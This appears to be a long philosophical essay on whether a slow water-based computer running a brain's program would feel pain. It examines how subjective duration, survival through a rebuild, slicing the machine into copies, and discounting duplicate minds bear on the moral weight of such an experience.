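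| Cutting the inputs | Continues without news of the world | Usually | Yes | Partly, if the cut lasts |
| Breaking gates one at a time | None at first, then errors | Depends on the gates | Eventually | Eventually |
| Resetting valves to change its desires | Different responses from then on | Could go either way | Yes by the old desires, no by the new | Yes, if it replaces the subject |

### A toothache that takes centuries

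Maudlin describes a computer that runs one cycle every thousand years. For 999 of those years its parts are widely scattered, and then someone puts it together for the cycle. This doesn't change the program it runs, so a computationalist has to accept that the usual experience accompanies the whole process. Maudlin finds this very odd but can't see how to turn the oddness into an objection. Tomasik accepts a similar conclusion about a machine that performs one operation every million years.

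If one second of mental life took a thousand cycles, a four-hour toothache on Maudlin's machine would take 14.4 billion years, slightly longer than the universe has existed. A pain is usually worse the longer it lasts, so whether this toothache is ordinary or by far the worst ever depends on whether its duration is measured in experienced time or physical time.

Bostrom and Shulman hold that it is ordinary. On their view, the length of an experience for the one having it is

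subjective duration = clock time × speed of computation

The water computer ran at one ten-millionth of a brain's speed and took about 4,600 years to go through a four-hour afternoon. The formula again gives four hours, so the computer's slowness doesn't change how much the pain counts. The pain would count for less only within a shorter period, such as the present century, in which hardly any of it takes place. In *Sentience and clock speed*, Tomasik considers a similar weighting for animals. If an hour of experience counted in proportion to the average rate at which neurons fire, an hour of a mouse's life would count 3.7 times as much as an hour of a human's, though he doubts that firing rate is a good measure of how fast experience goes.

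The view that subjective time is what matters has less argument behind it than its popularity suggests. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a forum essay, argues that most writers who distinguish subjective from objective time simply assert this view. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) poses the question by comparing five minutes of pain at the normal rate with ten minutes of the same pain while time seems to pass twice as fast. Both pains feel equally long.

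One argument for subjective time comes from Jason Schukraft, who worked on comparing the welfare of different species. When someone gets an electric shock, how much it hurts matters, not the strength of the current, and Schukraft sees no reason to treat duration differently. Mogensen answers this in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of his paper. If someone touches a hot stove, the strength of the stimulus is the temperature of the metal, and its duration is how long the hand stays there. Mogensen argues that we should ignore both and look at the sensation, but that the sensation also has a duration we can measure with a clock.

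### What felt duration might be

Mogensen's own argument begins with the difference between judging that time has passed and feeling it pass. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but firmly believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. So if felt duration matters, it must be something in the experience itself. He considers two theories of what that could be.

On the cognitivist theory, time feels slow when our thoughts speed up relative to the events we perceive. This fits reports from accidents. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. Mogensen finds the theory plausible, but he sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts are moving faster relative to outside events. Racing thoughts might make the pain more intense, but then it would be worse because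 of its intensity.

On the quantum theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer the more frames it fills. Some animals may have a faster frame rate than ours. The pied flycatcher, a small bird, can see a light flickering at up to 146 times a second, while people see a steady light above about 60. Mogensen objects to the view that more frames of pain are worse, because a mind could have continuous experience with no frames. If we counted each unbroken stretch as one frame, eight hours of unbroken pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second.

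He considers two reasons why frames might matter anyway. One is that a mind with more frames might notice peaks of pain that a slower one would average out. If the badness of a pain rose with the square of its intensity, alternating between intensities of 2 and 8 would have an average badness of 34, against 25 for a steady 5. This might matter for a slow plant connected to a real tooth, since the plant would blur the throbbing. But this gives no reason to think that a steady pain gets worse with more frames.

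The other possibility is that we are unconscious between frames, so that a faster frame rate fills more of each minute with pain. If each frame lasted 10 milliseconds and each gap 40, a faster rate could make the pain at most five times as bad, by closing all the gaps. Mogensen points out that what matters here is how much clock time the pain fills. He knows of no theory on which felt duration matters in itself, and he presents this as a challenge to those who think it does. He would put the chance that species differ in their rate of experience in a morally important way at 10–30%, while Schukraft put it at 70%.

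### The same life at different speeds

The strongest opposing intuition comes from simulations. Mogensen imagines tiny probes recording everything in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Engineers then simulate her life several times, with some runs taking under an hour and others taking decades. Each simulated Simone has the same experiences and notices nothing unusual, so many people conclude that the pleasures and pains in each life must be worth the same in total.

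One could defend that conclusion by claiming that experiences are equally good or bad if the subject can't tell them apart. Mogensen replies by imagining a mind with an unchanging pain and a memory of only a few milliseconds. The mind exists for one second in one case and for two seconds in another. We can pair each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment 2t of the longer one, and the mind couldn't tell the two moments in any pair apart. Yet two seconds of this pain are surely worse than one.

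He is right about the principle, but his example doesn't settle what to say about a slowed computer. If both of his minds run on the plant at its normal speed, the longer pain takes twice as many steps, whereas slowing the plant adds time without adding steps. A computationalist can therefore say that two seconds of pain are worse because there is more of the computation that pain consists in. They can't just count clock ticks, though, because an engineer might redesign a gate to take two ticks instead of one, and nobody would think this doubled the pain. They need a measure of how much of a computation there is that doesn't depend on how finely the engineers divided it up, and Bostrom and Shulman's formula doesn't provide one.

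The other defence appeals to computationalism itself. A Turing machine's table specifies which step follows which, but not how long each step takes, so if the mind is a computation of this kind, the time taken can't matter. Mogensen thinks this mistakes a gap in the model for a fact about the mind, because pains happen in time and a theory that leaves time out is incomplete. The reply is fair, but the original intuition doesn't depend on Turing machines. It seems just as natural to say that two brains have equally bad experiences if every physical event in one happens in the other at half the speed.

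For water computers, much of the dispute may disappear, depending on how someone slows them. A commenter on Mogensen's summary observed that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between signals without slowing the signals themselves. The commenter thought this wait was morally like a period of unconsciousness. Turning down the tap that fills a Pythagorean cup has the same effect, because each pulse still runs through the gates as quickly as before, but the troughs then stand still for longer. If the mind feels nothing during the wait, the toothache fills no more clock time than it did at full speed, so it counts once on Mogensen's measure too. Maudlin's scattered machine is the extreme case, with a wait of 999 years.

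One could object that experience might hold steady between updates, as the picture on a screen does. Mogensen mentions this possibility for brains. But then a paused plant would be in pain for as long as the pause lasted, and so might a set of gears lying in several different valleys. A computationalist who thinks a system has experiences only while running its program has good reason to reject this.

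Replacing the water with syrup is a harder case, because every pulse then takes longer to arrive and there is no extra wait to discount. If the badness of pain depends on clock time, syrup that slowed the plant by a factor of ten million would make the toothache ten million times as bad, although the person would complain no more than before. An engineer could likewise make a year of torture almost harmless by running it in a microsecond. These results seem to me worse than the lack of a theory of felt duration, but Mogensen's challenge shows that they rest on an intuition nobody has yet explained.

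Slowing the machine can do harm in other ways on any of these views. If input from the outside world still arrives at its normal speed, the mind's friends will seem to it to move and age too fast. And if the landowner takes the site back on a fixed date, halving the speed halves the life the mind has left.

### Surviving a rebuild

Suppose the landowner stops the clock, has the engineers record every trough and connection, demolishes the plant, and pays for an identical one in the next valley. The engineers fill the new troughs from the record, and the next thought about the dentist follows from the last. If computationalism is true, someone in the new plant has a toothache. Whether that is the same person depends on what it takes for a person to survive.

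According to physical continuity views, a person survives only if their body, or enough of their brain, continues to exist. These views usually allow gradual replacement, since our bodies exchange matter all the time, but they imply that a person doesn't survive if their body is destroyed and another is made from a description. According to psychological continuity views, a person survives if someone later has memories, intentions and character that descend from theirs through an overlapping chain. The chain can be long, so an old man may be the same person as a boy he no longer remembers being. Defenders of psychological continuity views disagree about whether the links must run through a living brain or whether a record would be enough.

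If the engineers refill the original pipes, both physical and psychological views can accept that the mind has survived, much as a patient survives after a surgeon stops and restarts their heart. The views disagree about the new plant in the next valley. On a physical view, the person died in the first valley and someone with their memories now lives in the second. On a psychological view that accepts records, the person has moved. Maudlin's scattered machine is an intermediate case because it uses the same parts every time. A defender of physical continuity could say that it survives, as a watch does when a repairer takes it apart and puts it back together, or could insist that a body has to keep working.

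The views' verdicts reverse when an engineer resets the valves. If the plant ends up with a different character, different memories and different aims, the body has survived without interruption, but little of the person's psychology has. A psychological view may imply that the engineer ended one person's life and started another's without damaging the machine.

Computationalism is compatible with both views. On this theory, the kind of mind a system has depends on the computation it is running, so the old plant and the new one have minds of exactly the same kind. Two printed copies of a novel also contain the same story, but burning one destroys that copy even if the other survives. Someone can accept that the mind depends only on the computation and still think that a person is more like the copy than the story. Bostrom and Shulman think that moving a mind from one computer to another can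 give it the survival it has reason to want, and that doing so with its consent need not be objectionable. This is separate from their claim that minds don't depend on a particular material.

A computationalist has some reason to favour a psychological view. If the pipes contribute only their computation to the mind, it is a little strange for someone's survival to depend on those particular pipes. But the engineers could use the same record to fill two new plants, and the original person can't be identical to both. This is a problem for any view on which a record is enough for survival.

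The preference account partly avoids the question of whether the original mind survives. If that mind wants its book finished and its children looked after, the mind in the new plant can do both, whether or not it is the same mind. If the original mind wants to be there itself, whether that preference is satisfied depends on what survival requires. The landowner could at least ask the mind what it wants before stopping the clock.

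Keeping a record of the machine's settings and connections would be cheap compared with building the plant. Storing the settings at eight bits for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 100 terabytes. Recording which of the hundred billion units each connection leads to takes about 37 more bits per synapse, which adds some 460 terabytes. All of this would fit on a few dozen hard drives. The record may save nobody if survival requires the original pipes, but otherwise it would make the loss of the machine an interruption rather than a death. A landowner who is unsure therefore has little reason not to keep one.

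## Slicing a water computer and counting the minds

In a thought experiment called the slicing problem, one water computer becomes two without any added water, which is possible because the gates have the same shape throughout their depth. Filling two new plants from one record, by contrast, takes twice the pipes and twice the water, so a computationalist would hardly be surprised to find two minds.

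### The sheet

The builders leave a narrow slit along the direction of flow down the middle of every pipe, cup and gate, and another down the middle of the pool that supplies them. When an operator presses a button, a thin, rigid sheet slides into all the slits at once. The sheet divides each stream into two thinner ones, one on either side, which collide and drop into the cups just as the full stream did. Pressing the button again raises the sheet, and the divided streams rejoin.

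If someone pours green dye into one side while the sheet is down, that side turns green and the other stays clear. A blockage on one side doesn't affect the other either. The computer is now two independent machines, each with half the water, running the same program in step on the same inputs. If computationalism is true and the program is the one for a toothache, how many toothaches are there?

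The answer depends on whether we count tokens or types. The phrase "toothache after toothache" contains three word tokens, one for each occurrence, but only two word types, "toothache" and "after". On the token view of minds, each separate run of the computation has its own mind, so the sheet turns one mind into two. On the type view, a mind corresponds to a kind of computation, so there is still only one. The type view can't rely on the two halves being side by side to get this count, because the engineers could move one half to another country and keep it in step with the other.

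On the token view, the operator can slice each half again, and ten rounds of slicing would turn one mind into 1,024. A stream ten centimetres wide would by then have become threads a tenth of a millimetre wide, and real water would probably stop working the gates before that. The designers of the gates call this a consciousness-multiplying exploit, meaning a simple operation that increases the number of identical minds without adding significant mass.

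They expect some people to object that the amount of experience in the world should be related to the amount of matter producing it. A computationalist has little reason to agree, since the same mind could run on a lake or, with smaller gates, on a pond. A more troubling objection is that a trivial change shouldn't create a whole mind. Chalmers used a similar idea to argue that replacing one neuron wouldn't abolish a toothache. But the sheet is a less trivial change than the single button makes it seem, because in a machine with 10¹² gates it divides every one of them.

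### When the halves begin to differ

A type theorist avoids the exploit only while the halves match. Sooner or later a drop will splash the wrong way on one side, and the type theorist then has to say when there are two minds. There are three possible answers:

- **Any difference is enough.** A second mind appears as soon as one trough is full on the left and empty on the right. But then tipping out a trough multiplies minds as cheaply as lowering the sheet did on the token view. An operator could slice the machine into a thousand parts and disturb each one differently.
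- **The second mind arrives by degrees.** As the halves drift apart, the machine goes from one mind towards two. But neither half is the original, so it is unclear which of them supplies the extra fraction. It is also unclear what the halfway stage would be like for anyone, since our own experience seems to come in single, bounded streams.
- **There is a threshold.** The second mind appears when the differences reach a certain size. One more trough then makes all the difference, and somebody has to explain why it was that trough.

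Error correction makes the first answer seem less plausible. If a gate in the left half fails and a majority vote corrects the error at the next step, the halves differ for one clock tick. The first answer implies that a second mind would exist for only that tick, although neither half would report anything unusual.

Small differences are not a problem for the token view, because it counts separate machines whether or not they match. But it needs a way to decide when one machine becomes two. In *Where Physics Meets Experience*, Yudkowsky (2008) raises this question about the Ebborians, imaginary aliens whose brains are like thick sheets of paper and reproduce by splitting down their thickness. For a short time, the two layers have separated but the charges in each still affect those in the other. One Ebborian asks exactly when there are two people. Another replies that the question is meaningless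 because no experiment depends on the answer. That reply is harder to accept if the splitting Ebborian has a toothache, because the number of people in pain may affect how much painkiller is needed.

### Whether there were two computations all along

One could object that the sheet only separates two computations that were already there. If we imagine a plane down the middle of the uncut machine, the water on each side moves in all the ways the computation requires.

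Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers the same question about a computer made of copper wire, which he divides in four steps:

1. Current runs along an ordinary wire.
2. Someone imagines a plane along the wire's axis, which no current happens to cross.
3. A thin sheet of insulation replaces the imaginary plane.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

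Imagining a plane changes nothing, and moving the halves apart only adds distance between systems that already work independently. If duplication happens at any step, it must happen when the insulation goes in. Before that, if something had blocked the upper half of the wire, current could have flowed around it through the lower half, but the insulation prevents this.

The same test works on water. If something blocks the left half of one input pipe in the uncut machine, water from the right spreads into the gap, and the left half of the gate behaves as though its input were running. The left half therefore isn't computing on inputs of its own. With the sheet down, the left half's output depends only on what happens on the left. By this test, there is one computation before the cut and two after it.

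This is the natural answer for anyone who has already used counterfactuals to argue that pails of water don't have minds. But it faces Maudlin's objection to counterfactuals. If the water flows smoothly enough, none of it would cross the middle even without the sheet. The sheet is then like the metal plates in Olympia's gears, because it changes what would have happened under other conditions but hardly affects what actually happens. If such an object can't start or stop a toothache, it is hard to see how it could add one. In practice, a real sheet would change the flow a little, because colliding streams splash and water drifts sideways, but the existence of a second toothache shouldn't depend on how much the water splashed.

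Someone who shares Maudlin's view could say that there were two minds before the cut, but it is then hard to stop at two. Suppose the machine would still work at a tenth of its thickness. It contains ten thin machines side by side, but any slab of adjacent layers would also work, and there are 55 of these, including the single layers. If the layers needn't be adjacent, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, and with a hundred layers there are about 10³⁰. Counting only machines that don't overlap brings the number for the ten-layer machine back to ten, but this rule serves only to keep the total down and doesn't follow from computationalism.

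Overlap also causes trouble after the cut. In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Pruss (2004) argues that if someone copies a person molecule by molecule, standard functionalism implies that there are then three persons, or perhaps one, when there should be two. In the sliced machine, a third mind might come from the two halves taken together. Each half runs the program, but so does the pair, if two matching full troughs count as a 1 and two matching empty troughs as a 0. As long as the halves start in matching states and get matching inputs, the pair would also respond correctly to different inputs. A token theorist therefore needs a reason not to count the pair as a mind, such as a rule that a mind's parts must affect one another.

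### Duplication and unification

Bostrom asks whether two brains, or two computers, in exactly the same conscious state produce two experiences or one. He calls the token answer (two) Duplication and the type answer (one) Unification. He sets aside whether there are two *persons*, since one person might conceivably have two identical experiences at once.

He gives four reasons for Duplication, the most direct of which is ethical. Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain, so pain would not be a reason to object to the copying. Torturing someone would also be no worse than leaving them alone if an exact copy of their tortured brain already existed somewhere else.

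He adds that such a copy may well exist. If the universe is infinite, chance processes will almost certainly have produced every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would occur whatever anyone did. Bostrom thinks we should reject a view that makes ethics pointless.

His third reason concerns evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a large enough universe, some observers will get a reading of 3.1 because of a fault. We can trust our reading because accurate readings are far more common than faulty ones. But if identical experiences count only once, each possible experience of seeing a reading occurs once, so accurate readings are no more common than faulty ones.

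Finally, Unification makes experience depend on events that seem irrelevant to it. Your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a state that a brain in a distant galaxy has already been in.

In a 2008 mailing list reply, Bruno called the argument from an infinite universe wishful thinking. He thinks ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some histories are more common than others. He is right that a thesis can have unwelcome consequences and still be true. Bostrom partly anticipates the complaint by suggesting that these consequences are part of what it *means* to say there are two experiences rather than one. Bruno's answer also doesn't clearly help Unification, since it is hard to call one history more common than another without counting or weighing occurrences.

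The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom found was by Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same signals. A surgeon swaps a small part of one for the matching part of the other, and repeats this until all the matter has changed ends. If you were one of those brains, you ended up at the other end, though there was no moment when you crossed the table. Zuboff infers that you were on both sides from the start, and eventually that there is only one person in all conscious life. Bostrom replies that there were two identical streams of experience throughout, whether the brains changed places or only exchanged their matter.

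### Fractions of a mind

If there is one toothache with the sheet up and two with it down, we also need to say how many there are when the sheet is only partly in place. Bostrom argues that the answer depends on the way the separation is incomplete.

Suppose the sheet divides one gate at a time. While it divides only one gate, and the two streams rejoin just below, no new experience occurs, because one gate is far too simple to have one. Once the divided region is large enough, and stays divided long enough, to have an experience by itself, part of the toothache occurs twice, perhaps the throbbing without the thought of the dentist. Each duplicated part occurs in full both times, so this case involves no fractions.

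Suppose instead that the sheet is leaky, so that at every point and every moment it has some chance of letting a signal through. There is one machine if it always leaks and two if it never does. At intermediate levels of leakage, no part of the experience is more separate than any other, and Bostrom suggests that there could be, for example, 1.78 identical experiences.

Bostrom reaches the same result without duplication by imagining a single computer with unreliable parts. Suppose that an AND gate gives the right answer with a probability of 0.99, and that this is a basic fact about how it works. The chance that a thousand such gate steps all come out right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Now suppose that, by luck, the machine runs the entire program for a toothache without an error. If the gates had been perfectly reliable, there would have been a toothache. If they had been purely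 random, the run would have matched the program only by coincidence. The toothache must disappear somewhere between these extremes, and a sharp cut-off seems arbitrary. He concludes that the quantity of experience declines as the gates become less reliable, so that such a machine might have 0.85 of a mind.

According to Bostrom, going from one unit of a pain to 0.3 is a change of the same kind as going from two people with that pain to one, so a toothache reduced in this way wouldn't feel any duller. This gives a critic of water minds a reply to Chalmers's fading argument, because if only the quantity of the toothache faded, the person would be right about how it felt at every stage. Bostrom doesn't claim that this would happen, only that Chalmers's argument hasn't excluded it.

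The comparison with two people is of limited help, because understanding how there could be one fewer sufferer doesn't explain what 0.3 of a sufferer would be, just as knowing what it is to have one fewer child doesn't explain 0.3 of a child. Bostrom allows that it may instead be indeterminate whether the unreliable machine runs the program, but he thinks fractions would then be a useful way to make the idea of a mind more precise.

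On Bostrom's view, the amount of pain also depends on fine distinctions among things that never happen. If a reliable gate has a separate device that might have disabled it but didn't, he is inclined to say that the program ran normally. If the gate itself is unreliable, there is less pain, even on a run without errors. An engineer could therefore reduce someone's agony by fitting valves that are inherently prone to slipping, even if none of them slipped.

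### The same afternoon twice

The operator could also leave the machine whole and run the toothache program on Monday and again on Tuesday. A token theorist would count two toothaches, but a type theorist seems bound to count one, since it is hard to see why repetition in time should matter if repetition in space doesn't. Tuesday's run would then add no suffering. It would also not be wrong to torture someone for a million years if an identical person had already gone through an identical million years.

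The plant is itself rerunning the steps that the person's brain went through on a real afternoon. If the computation is exactly the same, Unification implies that the plant's toothache *is* the person's toothache, which occurred before the engineers switched on the pumps. On this view, stopping the plant while it reruns that afternoon would prevent no pain. The plant would begin to matter as a separate mind only when it had thoughts that the person never had.

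A type theorist could restrict the rule to runs that take place at the same time. But suppose that the operator slices the machine and delays the left half, so that it goes through the same states as the right half one second later. If this makes two minds, a short delay has created a second mind, which the type theorist said the sheet couldn't do. Counting runs within an hour of each other as one leaves the same problem for delays of just over an hour. Also, under relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether two distant events are simultaneous, so they could disagree about how many toothaches there were.

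### Lowering and raising the sheet

On the token view, lowering the sheet on a mind in agony creates a second victim, even though the original mind notices nothing and nobody complains. This is as bad as building a second plant to run the same agony. The second mind's pain begins when the sheet comes down and lasts until the operator raises it, so the extra harm could be one second of agony or a year of it.

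Raising the sheet on two happy minds leaves one, which sounds like killing. Whether it is as bad depends on what makes killing bad. A utilitarian who adds up pleasures will count a whole future of them as lost. But if the halves still match, the remaining mind remembers everything either mind remembered and will carry out every plan they both had, so someone who objects to killing mainly because it destroys memories and frustrates plans will find little to object to. The designers of the gates compare the act to giving a general anaesthetic, which also stops a stream of experience and which few people think is wrong. The comparison is apt only if somebody will lower the sheet again, since a patient under anaesthetic normally wakes up.

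If the halves are no longer in the same state, raising the sheet is much worse. A trough that is full on the left and empty on the right becomes half full, and its float settles midway between 1 and 0. With enough such troughs, neither mind's thoughts would continue, and the operator would have destroyed both minds.

A utilitarian who counts tokens also has a reason to keep slicing happy minds, since each cut creates happy lives with almost no effort. Many people will find this absurd, but anyone who thinks it good to create happy people, and who can do it easily, faces the same conclusion about digital copies.

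Another objection is that the token view treats two ways of wasting water differently. Slicing the machine in two and pouring away one half looks like killing someone. Pouring half the water out of an uncut machine looks harmless, as long as the thinner streams still work the gates. Yet both acts leave the same thing, a working machine with half the water. If the total amount of experience is what matters, the two acts are nearly equal, because a half poured away at once has no time to feel anything. They differ much morally only if ending a life is bad in itself, or if the short-lived mind wanted to survive. Those views already imply that it is bad to create an ordinary person and immediately kill them, so slicing the machine raises no new problem.

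The type view has a worse problem. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol run on three machines with slightly different computations, and that they suffer pains of 10, 9 and 3, for a total of 22. An engineer then adjusts Bob's and Carol's machines until their computations match Alice's. Each machine now produces a pain of 10, but on the type view there is only one sufferer left, so the total has fallen to 10. The engineer has apparently done something good by more than tripling Carol's pain and slightly increasing Bob's, while doing nothing for Alice. A type theorist can answer that Carol no longer exists as a separate sufferer, but it is hard to believe that raising the pain in her machine helped her.

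### Weighing the water

A third rule avoids counting minds altogether and makes moral weight depend on how much substrate carries out the computation. Slicing then changes nothing, because the water is all still there, and pouring half of it away halves the weight. The three rules give these results if a whole machine has a weight of 1 and the gates still work with half the water:

| Machine | Count tokens | Count types | Weigh the substrate |
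|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut in two | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut in four | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the water removed, no cut | 1 | 1 | ½ |

Weighting each mind by its share of the substrate is attractive because pressing a button to lower a sheet and divide the computer doesn't make the moral total jump. If the sheet comes down off-centre, with nine-tenths of the water on one side, it creates two minds with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. But both minds have the same toothache, and the one with less water would have good reason to resent being told that its pain counted a ninth as much as the other's.

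Under this rule, an engineer could also make the toothache twice as bad by doubling the width of every stream, even though the program would run exactly as before. The results are stranger still when the rule compares different materials. The water computer with 10¹² gates held 10¹¹ litres in its gates, and a human brain takes up about 1.4 litres. By volume, a toothache in that computer would count about 70 billion times as much as the same toothache in a person. Weighing by mass gives much the same result, and there is no obvious way to convert between amounts of water and amounts of nerve cells.

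A more careful version weights a computer by the number of separate working machines its substrate could form. A water computer that would still run at a tenth of its thickness gets a weight of ten, and slicing it leaves the total at ten. This is the view that there were several minds all along, except that overlapping machines are not counted separately. It avoids comparing litres with neurons, but it makes moral weight depend on how much thinner the engineers could have made the pipes. A computationalist who says that the substrate doesn't affect what a mind feels would also need to explain why it has such a large effect on how much the feeling matters.

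### Discounting duplicates

Some philosophers agree that the sliced machine has two experiences but deny that the second adds as much value as the first. This claim is about ethics, not about how many minds exist, so it is compatible with token counting.

On one version, the wrongness of ending a simulated mind is proportional to how much it differs from the most similar mind still running, so we don't have to decide exactly when two computations are the same. If one machine adds A to B where another adds B to A, it would be odd to call the minds they run entirely different people. But the rule also implies that ending either of two identical minds is harmless, because the other remains. If two operators each drain one half of the sliced computer at the same moment, each can claim to have done nothing wrong, although no mind is left. To avoid this, the rule has to apply to the operators'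 combined effect.

One supporter of this approach applies it to farmed shrimp. About 500 billion of them die each year, but the supporter suggests that there might be only 10,000 relevantly different shrimp minds at birth and a million different environments, which would allow 10 billion distinct lives. Most shrimp lives would then be duplicates, and improving a tenth of the farms would achieve almost nothing, since the same bad lives would continue in the others. Making every farm identical could even reduce the total harm while making the average life worse. The supporter admits that these two numbers are guesses, and they are probably far too low, because any small difference in what two shrimp have seen makes their lives distinct. The conclusion about identical farms also has the same problem as Carol's case.

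Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft paper on population ethics, discounts duplicates more systematically. It begins with good lives. A world with a vast range of excellent lives seems better than an equally populous world that repeats a single life, even if the repeated life is slightly better than any in the varied world. Most people would also prefer a long life with many kinds of wonderful experience to one that repeated the best of them forever, even if they could never get bored.

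Under the Saturation View, every experience adds to the intensity at its place in a landscape of possible experiences, and similar experiences lie close together. The value at each place rises with intensity but levels off towards a limit. One function with this shape is

φ(x) = x / (1 + xᵏ)^(1/k)

where x is the intensity and a larger k keeps the curve close to a straight line for longer. Good and bad experiences go into separate totals, and the value of the world is the good total minus the bad. If k is 1 and each toothache has an intensity of 1, one toothache has a disvalue of 0.5 and two identical ones have a disvalue of about 0.67. The second adds only a third as much as the first, and no number of copies would bring the disvalue up to 1.

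Forethought expects the curve to level off much later. It might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the limit. Slicing one water computer would then almost exactly double the badness of its toothache, which is close to the token view's verdict. The discount would matter only if someone sliced minds on an astronomical scale or the universe already contained an astronomical number of copies. An infinite universe might contain infinitely many, which would revive Bostrom's worry that nothing we do makes a difference. Forethought suggests using numbers that allow infinitely small differences, so that one more experience can still add something.

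The discount is much less attractive for pain than for pleasure. Forethought compares a hell in which everyone suffers in their own way with a hell of identical copies, all living the worst of those lives. It finds the varied hell worse, but admits that the intuition is less clear than in the happy case. If suffering saturates, it can also become what the draft calls "cheap suffering". Once enough identical agony exists, adding any further amount does so little damage that one barely pleasant life could make up for it. In a sufficiently terrible world, it would then be permissible to keep slicing a water computer that runs a tortured mind, as long as someone elsewhere had a barely pleasant life.

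The obvious repair, letting happiness saturate while adding up suffering in full, would mean that a big enough catastrophe outweighs any possible amount of good, however improbable the catastrophe. One might have to choose an enormous amount of certain suffering over near-certain bliss with a minuscule risk of something worse. Forethought regards very bad worlds as the strongest argument against its own view, but argues that the alternatives have implications just as hard to accept. Still, the toothache of the copy in the last slice hurts as much as it would if there were no other copies.

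### Fields instead of computations

The designers of the gates would rather avoid the dispute by rejecting the assumption that computation alone produces minds. They find physical-field theories promising. On these theories, consciousness depends on the energy and arrangement of a region of some physical field, such as the electromagnetic field in a brain. Such a mind might be impossible to slice, because a complex field may have no spare dimension along which a sheet could divide it into two working copies. Even if someone did divide it, each part would have less energy than the whole, so the total amount of consciousness would stay the same or fall.

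The designers set out three things such a theory should provide. It needs a physical measure of how conscious a system is, and an explanation of why experience comes in unified streams with edges, perhaps based on natural boundaries in the field. It would also be more convincing if it explained why evolution used consciousness, for example because fields perform some calculations faster than separate nerve cells could. Nobody has yet produced a theory that does all this, and they present it as a programme for future research.

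Measuring consciousness by the energy of a field has some of the same problems as weighing the water. If less energy means less consciousness, then two people who describe identical toothaches may differ in how much their pain matters because one has a stronger field. Defenders could say that a weaker field would also make the pain feel milder or the brain work less well, but they would need evidence for this.

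The larger drawback is giving up substrate neutrality, and with it Chalmers's explanation of why a brain and a copy with the same organisation should have the same experiences. Qualia Computing's *Consciousness Isn’t Substrate-Neutral* argues for giving it up, but acknowledges the problem raised by Chalmers's switching argument, which seems to show that if experience needs a special substrate, engineers could build a system whose experience made no difference to what it did. Its proposed answer is that the special substrate works as an accelerator, doing certain computations faster, and that this helps explain why organisms with mixed substrates talk about consciousness at all. That would give experience a function in brains, but it wouldn't rule out a slower machine that performed the same function and gave the same reports without the accelerator.

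The plant may be such a machine. Its pulses copy the brain's signals, but the engineers did not try to copy the brain's fields. On a field theory, the plant's computation could therefore match the brain's perfectly without anyone in the plant having a toothache. To find out, the landowner would have to measure the fields around the pipes, and no one yet knows which readings would indicate pain.
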